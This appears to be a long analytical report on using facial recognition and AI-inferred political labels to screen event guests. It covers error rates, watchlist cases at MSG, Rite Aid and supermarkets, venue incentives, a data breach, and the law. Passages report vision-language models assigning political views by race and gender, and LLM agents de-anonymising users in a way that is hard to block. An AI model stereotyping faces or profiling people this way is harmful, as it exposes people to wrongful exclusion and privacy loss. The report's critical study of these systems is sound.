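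Heat maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence a prediction, showed that the network's predictions for men depended partly on their shirt collars. After the researchers cropped the collars out, accuracy for men fell from 65 to 61 per cent, the same as for women. Accuracy on photographs of members of the Danish parliament was 57 per cent for men and 61 per cent for women. Faces that the network classified as right-wing were more likely to be smiling, and right-wing women had slightly higher attractiveness scores. Candidates can choose whether to smile for a campaign photograph, so this study offers little support for a link between bone structure and politics.

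More recent tests have used general-purpose AI models, which anyone can ask about a photograph. *I Replicated a Famous Political Psychology Experiment*, a post on the blog elmerdata.ai, describes a 2026 test that gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 black-and-white face crops of 100 members of Congress. The model correctly identified the party of 76, compared with about 57 per cent for people in a 2010 experiment on Senate candidates. It identified 46 of the 50 Republicans but only 30 of the 50 Democrats.

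This is weak evidence that the model can infer politics from a stranger's face. Members of Congress are public figures, and the author did not check whether the model recognised any of them and relied on their known party. The errors on Democrats suggest that it did not recognise everyone. The author also did not match the two groups by age, gender or race, so the model could have scored well by using those differences.

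In *Demographic Biases in Political Ideology Attribution by Vision-Language Models*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) placed 40 computer-generated faces on the same politically neutral campaign advertisement and asked GPT-4o mini for each candidate's views. The model called Black candidates liberal or very liberal in 59 per cent of its answers and never called them conservative. It called white candidates liberal or very liberal in 30 per cent of its answers. It also rated women as more liberal than men. Because the faces did not belong to real people, there were no political views to detect, and the model could only apply stereotypes about race and gender.

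The model also gave more liberal answers when the researchers told it to speak as the person in the picture. Newer models may behave differently, but an organiser who asked one to sort a guest list by photograph would get confident answers whether or not the faces revealed anything about politics. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji similarly found that GPT-4o consistently judged people's competence and trustworthiness from their features.

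### What an organiser could do with it

A camera at an entrance would produce worse pictures than the laboratory did. Much of the signal could be lost there if it comes mainly from how people hold their heads for a portrait, though more might survive if it comes from stable features. Kosinski and colleagues think their result understates what is possible, because their sample was small, young and mostly liberal, and their algorithm was built to recognise people rather than predict their views. A better system might well beat .22, but it would have to do so by a very large margin to justify turning away a particular guest.

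The effect could be more useful for describing groups than individuals. With thousands of faces and identical cameras, an organiser might learn that Friday's audience leaned further right than Saturday's, although differences in age, gender and ethnicity would probably explain much of the gap.

Kosinski and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm cannot conclusively determine anyone's views. They call the algorithm a threat to privacy because small advantages over chance add up across large populations. A campaign that targets its ads slightly better than chance can gain votes, and ads sent to the wrong people cost it little. People also have less control over their faces than over what they post. Anyone can photograph a face without permission, and Kosinski points out that Facebook and LinkedIn profile pictures are public by default.

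Andrews and colleagues warn that even worthless predictions could be dangerous, because buyers may act on them. They mention a product marketed to defence contractors as able to detect "terrorism" and "bingo playing" from images of people. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) describe the growing use of face-based personality estimates in industry screening. A guest labelled an extremist from their face alone could not challenge the label by correcting a record or explaining an online post.

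## How often a combined system would turn away the wrong person

A face alone reveals so little about politics that an organiser screening a whole crowd would have to link each guest to a profile and take a political label from it. Mistakes in either step can turn away the wrong person. How many refusals are mistaken depends on the label's sensitivity (the share of the target group it catches), its specificity (the share of everyone else it clears) and the base rate (the share of the crowd that belongs to the target group).

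### Two crowds of 20,000

The inputs in these examples are assumed for illustration. An event has 20,000 guests. The system links 80 per cent of them to the right profile, and staff admit the rest. The label has a sensitivity of 75 per cent and a specificity of 80 per cent. These assumptions are fairly generous compared with the results of the 2018 Pew test of commercial voter files.

Suppose the organiser wants to bar supporters of a party who make up 30 per cent of the crowd, or 6,000 people. The system links 4,800 of them and correctly bars 3,600. It misses 2,400, half because it never linked them and half because it labelled them wrongly. Of the 14,000 other guests, it links 11,200 and wrongly bars 2,240, so about 38 per cent of the people it turns away are barred by mistake.

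Now suppose the organiser wants to bar activists from a particular movement, who make up 1 per cent of the crowd, or 200 people. The system links 160 of them and bars 120. It also links 15,840 of the other 19,800 guests and wrongly bars 3,168. About 96 per cent of the refusals are mistakes, although the software is the same.

An ordinary guest runs the same risk in both crowds, because the system refuses 16 per cent of the people it should admit. The difference is in how many correct refusals there are to set against the wrong ones. If b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, the share of refusals that are correct is

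b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × (1 − c)).

The linking rate does not appear in the formula because it reduces correct and wrong refusals by the same proportion, provided the system links activists and bystanders equally often. Better linking would catch more activists but also bar more bystanders, and 96 per cent of refusals would still be mistakes.

The calculation leaves out guests whom the system links to somebody else's profile. Lermen and colleagues distinguish two such errors in their work on pseudonymous accounts. The system may pick the wrong profile for someone who has one in the collection, or pick a profile for someone who has none. If the system gave 1,000 of the unlinked guests a stranger's profile, chosen at random from people like those in the crowd, it would wrongly bar about 200 more people in the activist case. In the party case it would bar about 365 more, of whom roughly 110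 would happen to be supporters.

### What a better label would change

The table keeps the linking rate at 80 per cent and improves the label.

| Target group | Sensitivity / specificity | Correctly barred | Wrongly barred | Missed | Refusals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party supporters (30%) | 75% / 80% | 3,600 | 2,240 | 2,400 | 38% |
| Party supporters (30%) | 95% / 95% | 4,560 | 560 | 1,440 | 11% |
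| Party supporters (30%) | 99% / 99% | 4,752 | 112 | 1,248 | 2% |
| Activists (1%) | 75% / 80% | 120 | 3,168 | 80 | 96% |
| Activists (1%) | 95% / 95% | 152 | 792 | 48 | 84% |
| Activists (1%) | 99% / 99% | 158 | 158 | 42 | 50% |

In the activist case, a label that was right about 99 per cent of linked activists and 99 per cent of everyone else would still produce one wrong refusal for every correct one. Nearly all of the improvement comes from specificity, the share of other people the label correctly clears. If a label caught every linked activist but still cleared only 80 per cent of other people, 95 per cent of refusals would be wrong. A label that caught 75 per cent of linked activists would have to clear about 99.92 per cent of everyone else for only one refusal in ten to be wrong.

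An organiser could instead bar only the guests with the most confident labels. If that lowered sensitivity to 30 per cent and raised specificity to 99 per cent, the system would bar 48 activists and 158 other people, and miss 152 activists. Lermen and colleagues found a similar trade-off when matching Reddit profiles. If only one profile in 10,000 had a true match, their system could still get nine in ten of its answers right, but it would find only about 9 per cent of the people who could be matched. That might be enough for an investigator who needs a few good leads, but an organiser trying to keep a movement out would miss most of its members.

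### A short list of named opponents

If staff write the list themselves, nobody has to infer the other guests' politics. The watchlist in the earlier concert example produced about 20 false alerts, whereas using the activist label on a crowd of the same size would wrongly bar more than 3,000 people.

The list can still contain people who should not be on it. ABA Journal's *Girl Scouts mom is ousted from Rockettes show* confirms that the system at Radio City Music Hall correctly recognised the lawyer whom guards turned away. Checking her driving licence would therefore not have helped her. People disputed the decision to list her.

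Lists also tend to grow when staff have a reason to add names. According to the FTC, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid told store security to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and its watchlist grew to tens of thousands of people. Employees often uploaded blurry camera stills or pictures taken on their phones. Over five days, one stored image set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. An organiser who told staff to add "known activists" could easily end up with a similar list, especially if the images came from crowd photographs.

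Sharing a list spreads its mistakes. The National Academies describe grocery stores that compile a list of shoplifters jointly with local competitors, and casinos that exchange lists of suspected cheats and card counters. If venues shared lists of political opponents in the same way, a person whom one manager added out of a grudge could be turned away from several venues.

Foodstuffs North Island had stricter rules when it trialled facial recognition in 25 New Zealand supermarkets between February and September 2024. RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025) reports that the watchlists were for people who had behaved in seriously harmful ways, such as violent offenders. Staff could not add anyone under 18 or anyone they thought vulnerable, and stores could not share their lists. Rules like these are easier to write for assault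 than for political affiliation, because an assault is a specific act that staff can record and check.

### How guards treat an alert

The New Zealand trial also provides unusually good figures on what staff do after an alert. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) reports that about 226 million face scans, including repeated scans of the same people, produced 1,742 alerts. Two trained employees had to verify each match before anyone acted on it, and staff confirmed 1,208 of the alerts, or 69 per cent. According to RNZ (2024), about half of the alerts led staff to approach the shopper, and in nine cases they approached the wrong person and asked two of the nine to leave. On these figures, about 1 per cent of approaches were mistakes, so careful checking seems to have stopped most of the bad alerts.

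The true number of mistakes may be higher. In *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a guest post for a New Zealand civil liberties group, Mary Sagen notes that the full inquiry report estimated up to 13 failures of the checking process. In another 104 cases, store notes did not make clear whether the match was right, whether staff had approached the person, or both. Sagen counts all 117 as potential failures. That is an upper limit, since staff may not have confronted the wrong shopper in the unclear cases, but the gaps in the notes make the real error rate impossible to calculate. Foodstuffs' *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* gives the company's success rate as over 98 per cent. This cannot be the share of alerts that were right, because staff confirmed only 69 per cent of them.

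The FTC alleges that Rite Aid did not test the accuracy of its facial recognition system or track false alerts, and that its employee training barely covered false alerts. Employees were instructed to approach most people on the watchlist, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. The FTC says that employees acting on false alerts also followed customers around the stores and searched them.

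Laboratory experiments suggest that having a person check alerts is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each pair disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw a simulated face recognition system's verdict, and then answered again. The system was right for 92.3 per cent of the pairs, and the researchers told participants so.

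The participants were right 65.3 per cent of the time on their own and 78.9 per cent with the system's help. They would have done better by accepting every verdict. When the system was wrong, seeing its verdict reduced their accuracy by 31 to 45 per cent, depending on how long they had seen the faces. When participants had called their first answer a guess, they switched to the system's wrong answer a third of the time. The system made only six errors per participant, and the photographs disappeared before anyone answered, whereas a guard can keep looking at the guest. The participants were members of the public, not guards.

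Job experience may not help much, though. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, found that trained passport officers did no better than students at picking the right face from an algorithm's list of candidates. Poor images make reviewers more dependent on the software. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions on human decisions* (2022), people relied more on the algorithm when masks hid part of the face, but were just as confident in their answers.

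The supermarket staff had much more time to check each alert than guards at a political event would. The trial produced an average of 70 alerts per store in seven months, or about one every three days. In the activist example, the system would flag 3,288 guests in one evening, or about 27 a minute if they all arrived within two hours. Checking their faces would not reveal which labels were wrong, so somebody would have to read the evidence behind each one. At five minutes per guest, that would take 274 hours.

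Even if thorough reading let reviewers clear 90 per cent of the wrongly flagged guests and keep 90 per cent of the real activists flagged, staff would still bar 317 people by mistake and only 108 correctly.

### Contesting a refusal

Showing identification does not always help a guest who is mistaken for someone on the watchlist. In April 2024, staff at a Foodstuffs supermarket in Rotorua mistook a shopper for a woman they had banned. She gave them identification and told them they had the wrong person, according to 1News' *Rotorua mother wrongly identified by supermarket as a thief* (2024), but they made her leave anyway. The company apologised and called it human error, and she later took her case to New Zealand's Human Rights Review Tribunal.

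Staff may also refer the person to someone else. In August 2026 security staff at a Sainsbury's supermarket in south London ordered a customer to leave over an incident he had nothing to do with. Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury's pauses AI facial recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected* reports that they told him to contact Facewatch, the company that supplies the system. Facewatch confirmed the mistake the next day. Retail Customer Experience's *UK supermarket pauses facial recognition system after customer wrongly accused* (2026) reports that Sainsbury's blamed its staff for mishandling a valid alert. The supermarket also said that the system was 99.98 per cent accurate and that a trained manager had to review every match, but neither prevented this mistake.

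Earlier in the year, Sainsbury's staff had ejected another man who was not in Facewatch's database. GB News' *Sainsbury's shopper wrongly kicked out of store after 'Orwellian' facial recognition software* reports that he had to send the company his passport and a photograph to find this out. Someone wrongly turned away from a concert can't come back for it the next day, as a shopper can.

A political label would be harder still to contest. A guest's denial would prove little, because an activist who wanted to get in would also deny being one. Proof of party registration might help in states that record it, but it would not settle whether someone belonged to a movement. The guest would also need to know the reason for the refusal, but Rite Aid, for example, told its employees not to reveal that it used facial recognition. If the company uses such a system again, its settlement with the FTC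 requires it to give written notice to everyone it adds to the system or acts against, and to set up a complaint procedure. A venue could adopt the same rules voluntarily, but it would have to send the notice before the event for an appeal to help.

### What an organiser could do today

Watchlist software and estimates of people's party affiliation are already on sale, subject to legal limits, and ticket accounts supply buyers' names. The organiser would still have to connect these parts, test the combined system, and find enough staff to check its labels and deal with people who are refused entry.

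Nearly all of the political screening would have to happen before the doors open. In the preceding weeks, staff could label ticket buyers, review the doubtful cases and cancel tickets. The cameras at the gate would mainly catch listed people who came on somebody else's ticket. Companions whose names were not in the ticket records would arrive unlabelled.

Language models have made the research much cheaper, but it still misses people. In two smaller tests by Lermen and colleagues, AI agents identified between 25 and 52 per cent of the Reddit users they looked for, and between 72 and 90 per cent of the names they gave were right. Newer models would probably do better. Some models may refuse such requests, but the researchers warn that much of the work is difficult to block because it looks like ordinary summarising. Cheaper research lets an organiser label more people, but the base rate stays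 the same, so screening a larger crowd for a rare group also produces more wrong labels to check.

Screening is manageable for a small event. Suppose 200 people apply to attend a campaign dinner, two of them are hostile activists, and the organiser can link everyone to a profile. The same 75/80 label would flag about 41 people, nearly all of them wrongly, but one employee could read 41 files in a day and phone anyone whose file left doubt. An arena can also run a short watchlist of named opponents, as Madison Square Garden did with lawyers.

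An organiser could use the system to bar a party's supporters from an arena only by accepting very poor results. With the illustrative label, the system would keep out 60 per cent of the supporters and turn away about one in six of everyone else. If the target were a small movement, automatic refusal would be unworkable, and the label would at most help the organiser choose which guests to investigate by hand.

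## Why owners and vendors are tempted, and what exposure costs them

A commercial arena that barred one party's supporters would lose a lot of money. MSG Entertainment's *Madison Square Garden Entertainment Corp. Reports Fiscal 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives revenue of $1,060.8 million from about 6.4 million guests in the year to 30 June 2026, or roughly $166 a guest. With the illustrative label, an arena screening 20,000 people for party would turn away 5,840 of them and, at $166 each, lose nearly $1 million in one evening. The average is crude because it includes rent and sponsorship and leaves out ticket money that goes to the teams, but any reasonable estimate of the loss would be large.

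Barring lawyers costs far less. If each of the 1,200 or so people on MSG's watchlist would otherwise have gone to one event a year, the company gave up about $200,000, or 0.02 per cent of its revenue. It probably lost less, since it could sell their seats to others at popular shows. Lost revenue therefore discourages an arena from screening by party, but it would hardly stop an owner from barring a list of personal enemies.

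A political organiser hosting a campaign dinner, by contrast, cares more about having a friendly audience than filling the room. Few opponents are likely to apply, so the organiser loses little by refusing them. A security vendor earns the same fee whether its client is looking for thieves or critics, and suffers only if a scandal drives away other clients. A data broker can sell the same records to many customers and has little reason to ask what a venue will do with them.

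### Violence and disruption

Safety is the easiest motive to defend. The Mix, a bar in San Francisco's Castro district, began using scanning kiosks from a company called PatronScan after a customer assaulted its doorperson. *Two Castro Bars Decide to 'Pause' Use of Facial Scanning Tech* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a manager as saying that the bar had had no fights since then, and less theft and vandalism. The manager gave no figures, and other changes at the bar may have contributed. The New Zealand supermarket trial offers firmer support, since Foodstuffs credited it with a 16 per cent reduction in harm.

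Recognising a dangerous person does not always prevent violence. When a doorperson at Midnight Sun, a bar across the street from The Mix, tried to refuse entry to a man she knew to be violent, he allegedly assaulted her. She had already recognised him, so a camera alert would have given her no new information. Entry records might still have helped the police find the man sooner, and Brian Aranda, the director of operations at two neighbouring bars, defends the system on those grounds.

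An organiser who bars a whole movement to prevent disruption may mostly refuse people who came only to watch. If one in 20 of the activists in the earlier example had planned to disrupt the event, only about six of the 3,288 refusals would have prevented a disruption. The hosts of the DeploraBall had better grounds for concern, because their event was political and a protest there was quite likely. But searching bags, posting guards and removing people who disrupt the event would protect it without anyone guessing at guests' politics.

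### Protecting performers

Venues have a strong reason to scan crowds for stalkers, since a stalker may look like any other fan and the performer's security team may already have a photograph. Taylor Swift's team has used face recognition at her concerts for this purpose. But when she married Travis Kelce at Madison Square Garden in July 2026, the arena limited its own surveillance.

ABC7 New York's *Rally held outside Madison Square Garden over use of face recognition technology* (2026) reports that the arena turned its surveillance cameras off for the wedding. Michelle Dahl of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project concluded from this that the technology was "not actually that necessary for security".

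The details weaken that conclusion. According to Paste Magazine's *Madison Square Garden turned off its surveillance system for Taylor Swift's wedding*, which summarises WIRED's reporting, the company restricted access to its interior Genetec system for seven hours on 2 July and again on the wedding night. A handful of company leaders and engineers kept access, and the exterior cameras stayed online. Genetec's software follows people inside the building, while a separate system recognises faces at the entrances. The wedding guests were invited and reportedly had to sign confidentiality agreements. An arena could reasonably decide that a wedding needs less monitoring than a concert open to anyone with a ticket.

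The wedding is better evidence of a client's bargaining power. Schneier on Security quotes Evan Greer of Fight for the Future, who called Swift's position "privacy for me, surveillance for thee". Ordinary ticket-holders have no comparable way to negotiate.

### Partisan audiences and sponsors

A client with that much influence could also ask an arena for more screening. A campaign renting an arena for a rally, for example, might bring a list of hecklers and ask the venue to load their faces into its system. The campaign would get a quieter event, and the arena would collect its rent whether or not the people on the list got in. This is the most plausible way for a commercial arena to take part in political screening, because the empty seats would mostly hurt the client.

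There is little evidence that audiences or sponsors have asked for political screening. The hosts and many guests of the DeploraBall presumably wanted to celebrate without opponents present, but the men who had built the search tool reportedly took the initiative. MSG's records show that it gave free tickets to political allies, which wins their favor without turning anyone away. A sponsor that sells soft drinks or insurance to both parties' voters would have good reason to avoid an arena known for excluding one party's supporters.

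### Settling scores and deterring critics

An owner's private grievances explain MSG's conduct better than a political programme does. Besides the lawyers and the designer of the "Ban Dolan" shirt, the company has reportedly acted against people who protested inside its venues. Paste Magazine's *MSG is suing Wired over recent surveillance article* says WIRED's April 2026 investigation described the company tracking protesters against James Dolan and sometimes removing them. Those cases are weaker evidence of a grudge than the shirt designer's ban, because any arena might remove people who interrupt a game.

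Deterrence is harder to establish, because a penalty can deter only people who know about it. The law firms affected by MSG's ban on lawyers knew about it. A whistleblower with a case against the company has said that law firms declined to take it because they feared a ban. If he is right, the ban protected MSG from at least one lawsuit at very little cost. But this is only his side's account, and a firm may cite the fear of a ban to avoid telling a client that his case is weak.

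ABA Journal's *Lawsuits challenging Madison Square Garden's lawyer ban are abating; only 2 remain* describes a proposed class action that accused MSG of collecting biometric information "to intimidate actual and prospective litigants and their attorneys". It also reports that the first firm to challenge the ban, Davidoff Hutcher & Citron, had dropped its suit. The firm had represented ticket resellers against MSG, and MSG had no reason to exclude its lawyers once that dispute was resolved. Larry Hutcher said he cared more about getting his colleagues into the Radio City Christmas show than about continuing the fight. The firm did not oppose MSG's appeal against a $600 award to one of its lawyers, and the appeal court reversed the award.

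Hutcher's decision shows why such bans are hard to challenge, though it does not show that the ban won MSG the original dispute. A wealthy company can usually wait longer than an excluded lawyer, who loses a few evenings out, can return to the venues when the case ends, and would have to spend far more than $600 on litigation to establish a principle.

The file on three campaigners against face scanning could not have deterred them while it was secret. Cox reports that it was dated 23 December 2022, when the ban on lawyers was national news. It included a post Greer had written 16 hours earlier, asking which New York City Council members might introduce a face recognition ban like Portland, Oregon's. Whatever the file was for, someone at MSG was recording the start of a campaign for legislation. The campaigners learned of the file only when hackers published it, and it gave them new material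 to use against the company.

### More uses for the same equipment

Once a venue has paid for cameras, software and guards, it can add another category of unwanted guest for almost nothing. The vendor also has a reason to suggest new categories, because a system that only catches banned fans is harder to sell than one that also speeds up queues, checks ages and recognises big spenders.

MSG owns venues and has also invested $6 million in Xtract One, which makes security gates, so it stands to gain if other venues buy them. Xtract One's chief executive has described a hypothetical case in which a venue loads a face from social media into its system. The remark does not show that any venue has done this, and the face might belong to someone who had posted a threat. But staff could load the face of someone who had posted a political opinion in the same way.

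Earlier sales claims were broader. In 2018 Ticketmaster announced an investment in Blink Identity, a company whose cameras would match concertgoers' faces to their tickets. Blink's website promised "usable and sharable data on each person", as quoted in *Musicians and Fans Unite to Keep Facial Recognition Tech Out of Concerts* (Reilly, 2019). Its founders advertised a decade of work on biometric identification in the Middle East for the US Department of Defense. The system was meant to give fans faster entry and venues the data. Greer doubted that entry would be faster, since fans would still have to queue for a physical search.

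PatronScan sells bars access to other bars' experience with a customer, which a single bar could not gather on its own. *Three Castro Bars Raise Privacy Concerns With Facial Recognition Cameras* (Barmann, 2026) describes the company's "flag networks", which let a business warn others nearby about a problem guest. At least nine Castro bars reportedly belonged to one, although only three of them had the camera kiosks. Each bar that joins makes the network more useful to the others, which gives the next bar a stronger reason to subscribe.

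PatronScan denies using facial recognition. It says its cameras help door staff compare a customer's face with the photograph on a scanned identity document, that it does not record biometric data, and that it deletes scanner data after 21 days. If so, the flag is tied to the customer's identity document rather than their face. The effect on a banned customer is similar, because every bar on the network can learn their name and that they were banned. The company has reportedly faced a class action in Illinois over biometric data, but the suit alone does not settle whether the denial is true.

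A shared list also leads staff to act on accusations made at other venues. A doorperson who sees another bar's flag did not witness the incident and may not know whether the customer threw a punch or argued with a manager about politics. Checking would take time, and admitting someone who later caused trouble would look worse than refusing someone harmless. No reporting on the Castro network suggests that bars used it for political flags.

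The temptation is simpler for data brokers, because they have already collected the records and an extra sale is nearly all profit. Gravy Analytics, for example, was already offering its party segments for sale. A broker can supply the label without believing in political screening or even knowing that it is taking place.

### Staff, artists and ticket buyers

Staff time is one of the smaller costs. Reading the evidence behind every flag in the activist example would take 274 hours, or about $8,200 at an assumed wage of $30 an hour. Turning away all 3,288 flagged guests would cost about $546,000 in revenue at MSG's average per guest. A commercially sensible arena would pay staff to review the flags, even though the review would not correct every mistake.

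Artists can do venues more harm, because a venue without performers has nothing to sell. In September 2019 Fight for the Future recruited musicians including Tom Morello of Rage Against the Machine, Amanda Palmer and Sadie Dupuis of Speedy Ortiz to oppose face recognition at concerts. It also published a "report card" on festivals. Reilly reports that Bonnaroo, Pitchfork, Governors Ball and Electric Forest said they would not use the technology, while Coachella, Lollapalooza and EDC would not commit either way. Dupuis said her band would state its position when negotiating bookings. Ticketmaster replied that it had no current plans to use face recognition at its clients' venues and that any future use would be voluntary for fans.

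The campaign won these promises within three weeks, but they were easy to make. Ticketmaster had not put the Blink system into service, and festivals in fields have fewer permanent entrances to equip than arenas. The promises also did not keep face recognition out of live events for long, as the Cleveland Browns' enrolment programme shows. Football teams do not need to persuade touring musicians to appear, and fans who enrol get a shorter queue.

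In 2023 more than 100 artists, including Morello, went further and pledged to boycott venues that scan faces. MSG kept its system. A boycott hurts an arena only if the artists who sign could have filled it and no one else wants the date. A band that plays clubs loses no money by refusing to play Madison Square Garden, and neither does the arena. A star who could sell it out several times would give up a lot of money by refusing, and another star would probably take the booking.

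The public's distrust of face recognition has not obviously affected ticket sales either. In a 2019 Pew survey of more than 4,000 Americans that Reilly cites, only 36 per cent trusted technology companies to use face recognition responsibly, and 17 per cent trusted advertisers. The survey did not ask about arenas, and people who dislike the practice may still buy a ticket, especially if they can't see the event elsewhere.

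MSG's accounts suggest that many do. Its revenue rose by 13 per cent and its operating income by 16 per cent in the year to June 2026. *Madison Square Garden Sports Corp. Reports Fiscal 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) says that MSG Sports, the sister company that owns the Knicks, earned more per game from tickets, suites and sponsorship. The Knicks won the championship that season, which could easily have hidden any loss from bad publicity.

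The Christmas show is a better test, because its sales depend little on basketball and guards had turned away the Girl Scout troop's chaperone there. It sold more than 1.2 million tickets in the 2025 season, its highest attendance in 25 years, according to MSG Entertainment's *Madison Square Garden Entertainment Corp. Reports Fiscal 2026 Second Quarter Results* (2026). Three years of press coverage may have reduced sales, but not by enough to prevent a 25-year high. The figures are almost no guide to the response to the leaked files, because hackers published those files only two weeks before the financial year ended.

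### The theft of June 2026

A venue that collects information about its guests also has to protect it. The criminal group ShinyHunters said it broke into MSG's systems on 5 June 2026. The Next Web's *ShinyHunters published 45GB of Madison Square Garden data* reports that the group demanded a ransom by 15 June and published 45 gigabytes of files the next day, after the company had not paid.

The size of the theft is uncertain. The hackers claimed to have stolen 26 million customer and corporate records. Have I Been Pwned's *Madison Square Garden Sports Data Breach* (2026), an entry in a public database of breaches, reports 9.8 million email addresses. Both figures could be right, because one person can appear in several records and some records may contain no email address.

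It is also doubtful that guests' face data leaked. The Next Web refers to biometric tracking logs, and Bloomberg Law's *Madison Square Garden Sued After ShinyHunters Data Leak News* (2026) reports an allegation in a lawsuit that the files contain "biometric-driven" information from threat assessments. But Have I Been Pwned lists only names, email and postal addresses, phone numbers and customer service records, and WIRED found no sign of guests' face data in the documents it examined. A written report about someone a camera recognised could fairly be called biometric-driven without containing a face template. The distinction matters to guests because they cannot change their faces the way they can change a leaked email address.

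Carlos Avalo, who had attended a concert at the arena in September 2025, filed a proposed class action in federal court in New York on the day the data appeared. He accuses MSG of negligence and seeks at least $5 million. That figure is a poor guide to what the company might pay, because it is the usual minimum for a class action of this kind in federal court. *Madison Square Garden Data Breach Class Action Lawsuit* (Levine, 2026) describes another suit, Pitt v. MSG Sports and MSG Entertainment, and reports that there was no settlement by early July.

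Such suits can also be withdrawn before a court decides whether the company was careless. In a separate breach of MSG in 2025, another group exploited a flaw in Oracle software and exposed the names and Social Security numbers of about 131,000 people, mostly employees and contractors. A former employee sued in March 2026 and withdrew the case two days later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Madison Square Garden Worker Drops Suit Over Oracle Data Breach* (2026).

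So far the theft has probably hurt MSG more through embarrassment than through damages. It let outsiders read the file on the campaigners and the notes on celebrities, and led to the company suing WIRED over an article based on them. A venue that kept political labels would be taking a greater risk. A thief could publish every guest's supposed party, including the wrong guesses, and people who had only bought a ticket might lose friends or jobs.

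### Two bars and an arena

On 8 August 2026 two Castro bars, Badlands and Toad Hall, stopped using PatronScan after complaints from customers and a petition by Fight for the Future. Aranda, who runs operations at both, said staff would check IDs by hand while the bars reviewed their practices. He called the decision a pause and continued to defend the technology. Six days later, demonstrators gathered outside Madison Square Garden to demand a law against face scanning by businesses. MSG responded that people had always recognised each other's faces and "we just do it electronically".

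The bars' customers had an unusually strong reason to object. The Advocate's *San Francisco gay bars back off AI-assisted face scanning technology* (2026) notes that many people regard gay bars as havens for those who are not publicly out. Greer warned that the Trump administration, a company or a criminal might obtain a database of queer people. A record of a visit to Badlands can suggest more about a person's private life than a record of a visit to a Knicks game.

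Clientele cannot be the whole explanation, because The Mix serves much the same community and kept its kiosk. Its manager was thinking of a recent assault and believed the system was working. 1015 Folsom, a San Francisco nightclub, also kept its kiosk. Aranda spoke for both of the bars that paused, so the two pauses may have been a single management decision, which is too little evidence for a general rule about how bars respond to protest.

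Competition probably made some difference. Someone who dislikes the kiosk at one Castro bar can walk to another, and the bar can go back to checking documents by hand the same evening. A Knicks fan can't watch the team's home games at any other arena. A touring act can choose another New York venue, but MSG may run that one too, since it also runs Radio City and the Beacon Theatre.

Dolan's control matters at least as much. His family holds the company's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Based on the share counts in MSG Entertainment's accounts, that gives the family more than 60 per cent of the votes, so other shareholders could not force a change even if the publicity began to hurt profits. Dolan is therefore under less pressure to drop an embarrassing policy than a manager who could lose his job over it. He has also defended this policy in public for years, and giving it up would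 mean conceding to people he regards as adversaries.

Regulators have not made the policy expensive. New York's liquor authority accused MSG of breaching its licences by shutting out lawyers, and Dolan called the agency "gangster-like" and held up its chief's phone number and email address on television. Kost (2026) reports in *State drops case over MSG lawyer blacklist, issues $30K fine for paperwork* that the authority withdrew the access charges in July 2026. Three venues paid $10,000 each over an unauthorised corporate change, a total equal to about 15 minutes of the company's revenue. The authority said the deal did not endorse the exclusions and that it could still review future complaints.

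Brad Hoylman-Sigal, the Manhattan borough president, suggested that the team's success on the basketball court had helped in the settlement. "No one wants to cross an organization that's winning," he told the New York Times (Rubinstein and Kilgannon, 2026, *Inquiry Into Dolan's Use of Facial Recognition Ends in Slap on Wrist*). He offered no evidence that the championship influenced the settlement, and a three-year case may end for many reasons.

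Politicians seemed less reluctant in August. Lane reports that the mayor's administration and 28 of the 51 council members backed the proposed city restrictions on face scanning, although the council's speaker had not endorsed them. Small businesses objected that they need the technology to combat theft. MSG appears to take the political risk seriously. According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security, its suit against WIRED complains of "the foreseeable regulatory and political consequences" of the coverage. A ban would stop MSG from scanning faces, which customers and musicians have not managed to do, and would apply equally to the many New York shops that scan faces and have never had a dispute with a critic.

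## May a venue refuse people for their politics?

In most of the United States, a privately owned arena may turn away a guest for supporting a political party. An owner could argue that the arena is private property, that owners may refuse anyone unless a law forbids the reason, that laws seldom forbid refusing people for their politics, and that facial recognition only helps staff carry out a lawful choice. This is mostly right under American law, but each premise has exceptions. One of the largest is in New York, where a 1941 statute gives people over 21 with a ticket to a concert or play the right to enter, whatever the owner thinks of them.

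### Private property with public benefits

MSG's lawyer, Randy Mastro, told a New York appeals court in October 2023 that MSG was a private entertainment venue with a right to exclude anyone it wanted, according to Bloomberg Law. He based this on state common law, which judges have built up case by case. The state's lawyer, Anthony Raduazo, conceded that MSG could exclude whomever it liked, but said it could not do that and keep selling alcohol.

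A broad right to exclude lets door staff turn away someone who worries them without first collecting proof, and it spares the owner from having to defend every refusal in court.

Critics reply that a large arena depends on the public in ways that a private house does not. In *Elected Officials & Privacy Advocates Demand MSG Entertainment End Use of Facial Recognition* (2023), Brad Hoylman-Sigal, then a state senator, listed a state tax abatement worth about $43 million a year, a special city permit and several liquor licences. These benefits give officials bargaining power, but they have not made MSG a public body. An association of trial lawyers asked the courts to treat the company as a common carrier, a business such as a railway that must serve the general public. The Appellate Division, First Department, which hears appeals from Manhattan, refused in *Hutcher v Madison Sq. Garden Entertainment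 Corp* (2023).

Legislators can also narrow the right to exclude. The law professor Eugene Volokh, who surveyed local bans on political discrimination for the New York University Journal of Law & Liberty in 2021, argues that property owners generally have no First Amendment right to exclude speakers or speech they dislike. A city council could therefore usually ban arenas from refusing people over their politics. Volokh does not claim to know whether such bans are good policy.

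### The grounds that federal law leaves out

American discrimination law mostly works by listing forbidden reasons for refusing someone, which supports the owner's second premise. The federal list for public accommodations is short. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can Places of Public Accommodation Exclude People Based on Their Politics* notes that it omits sex, sexual orientation and age as well as politics.

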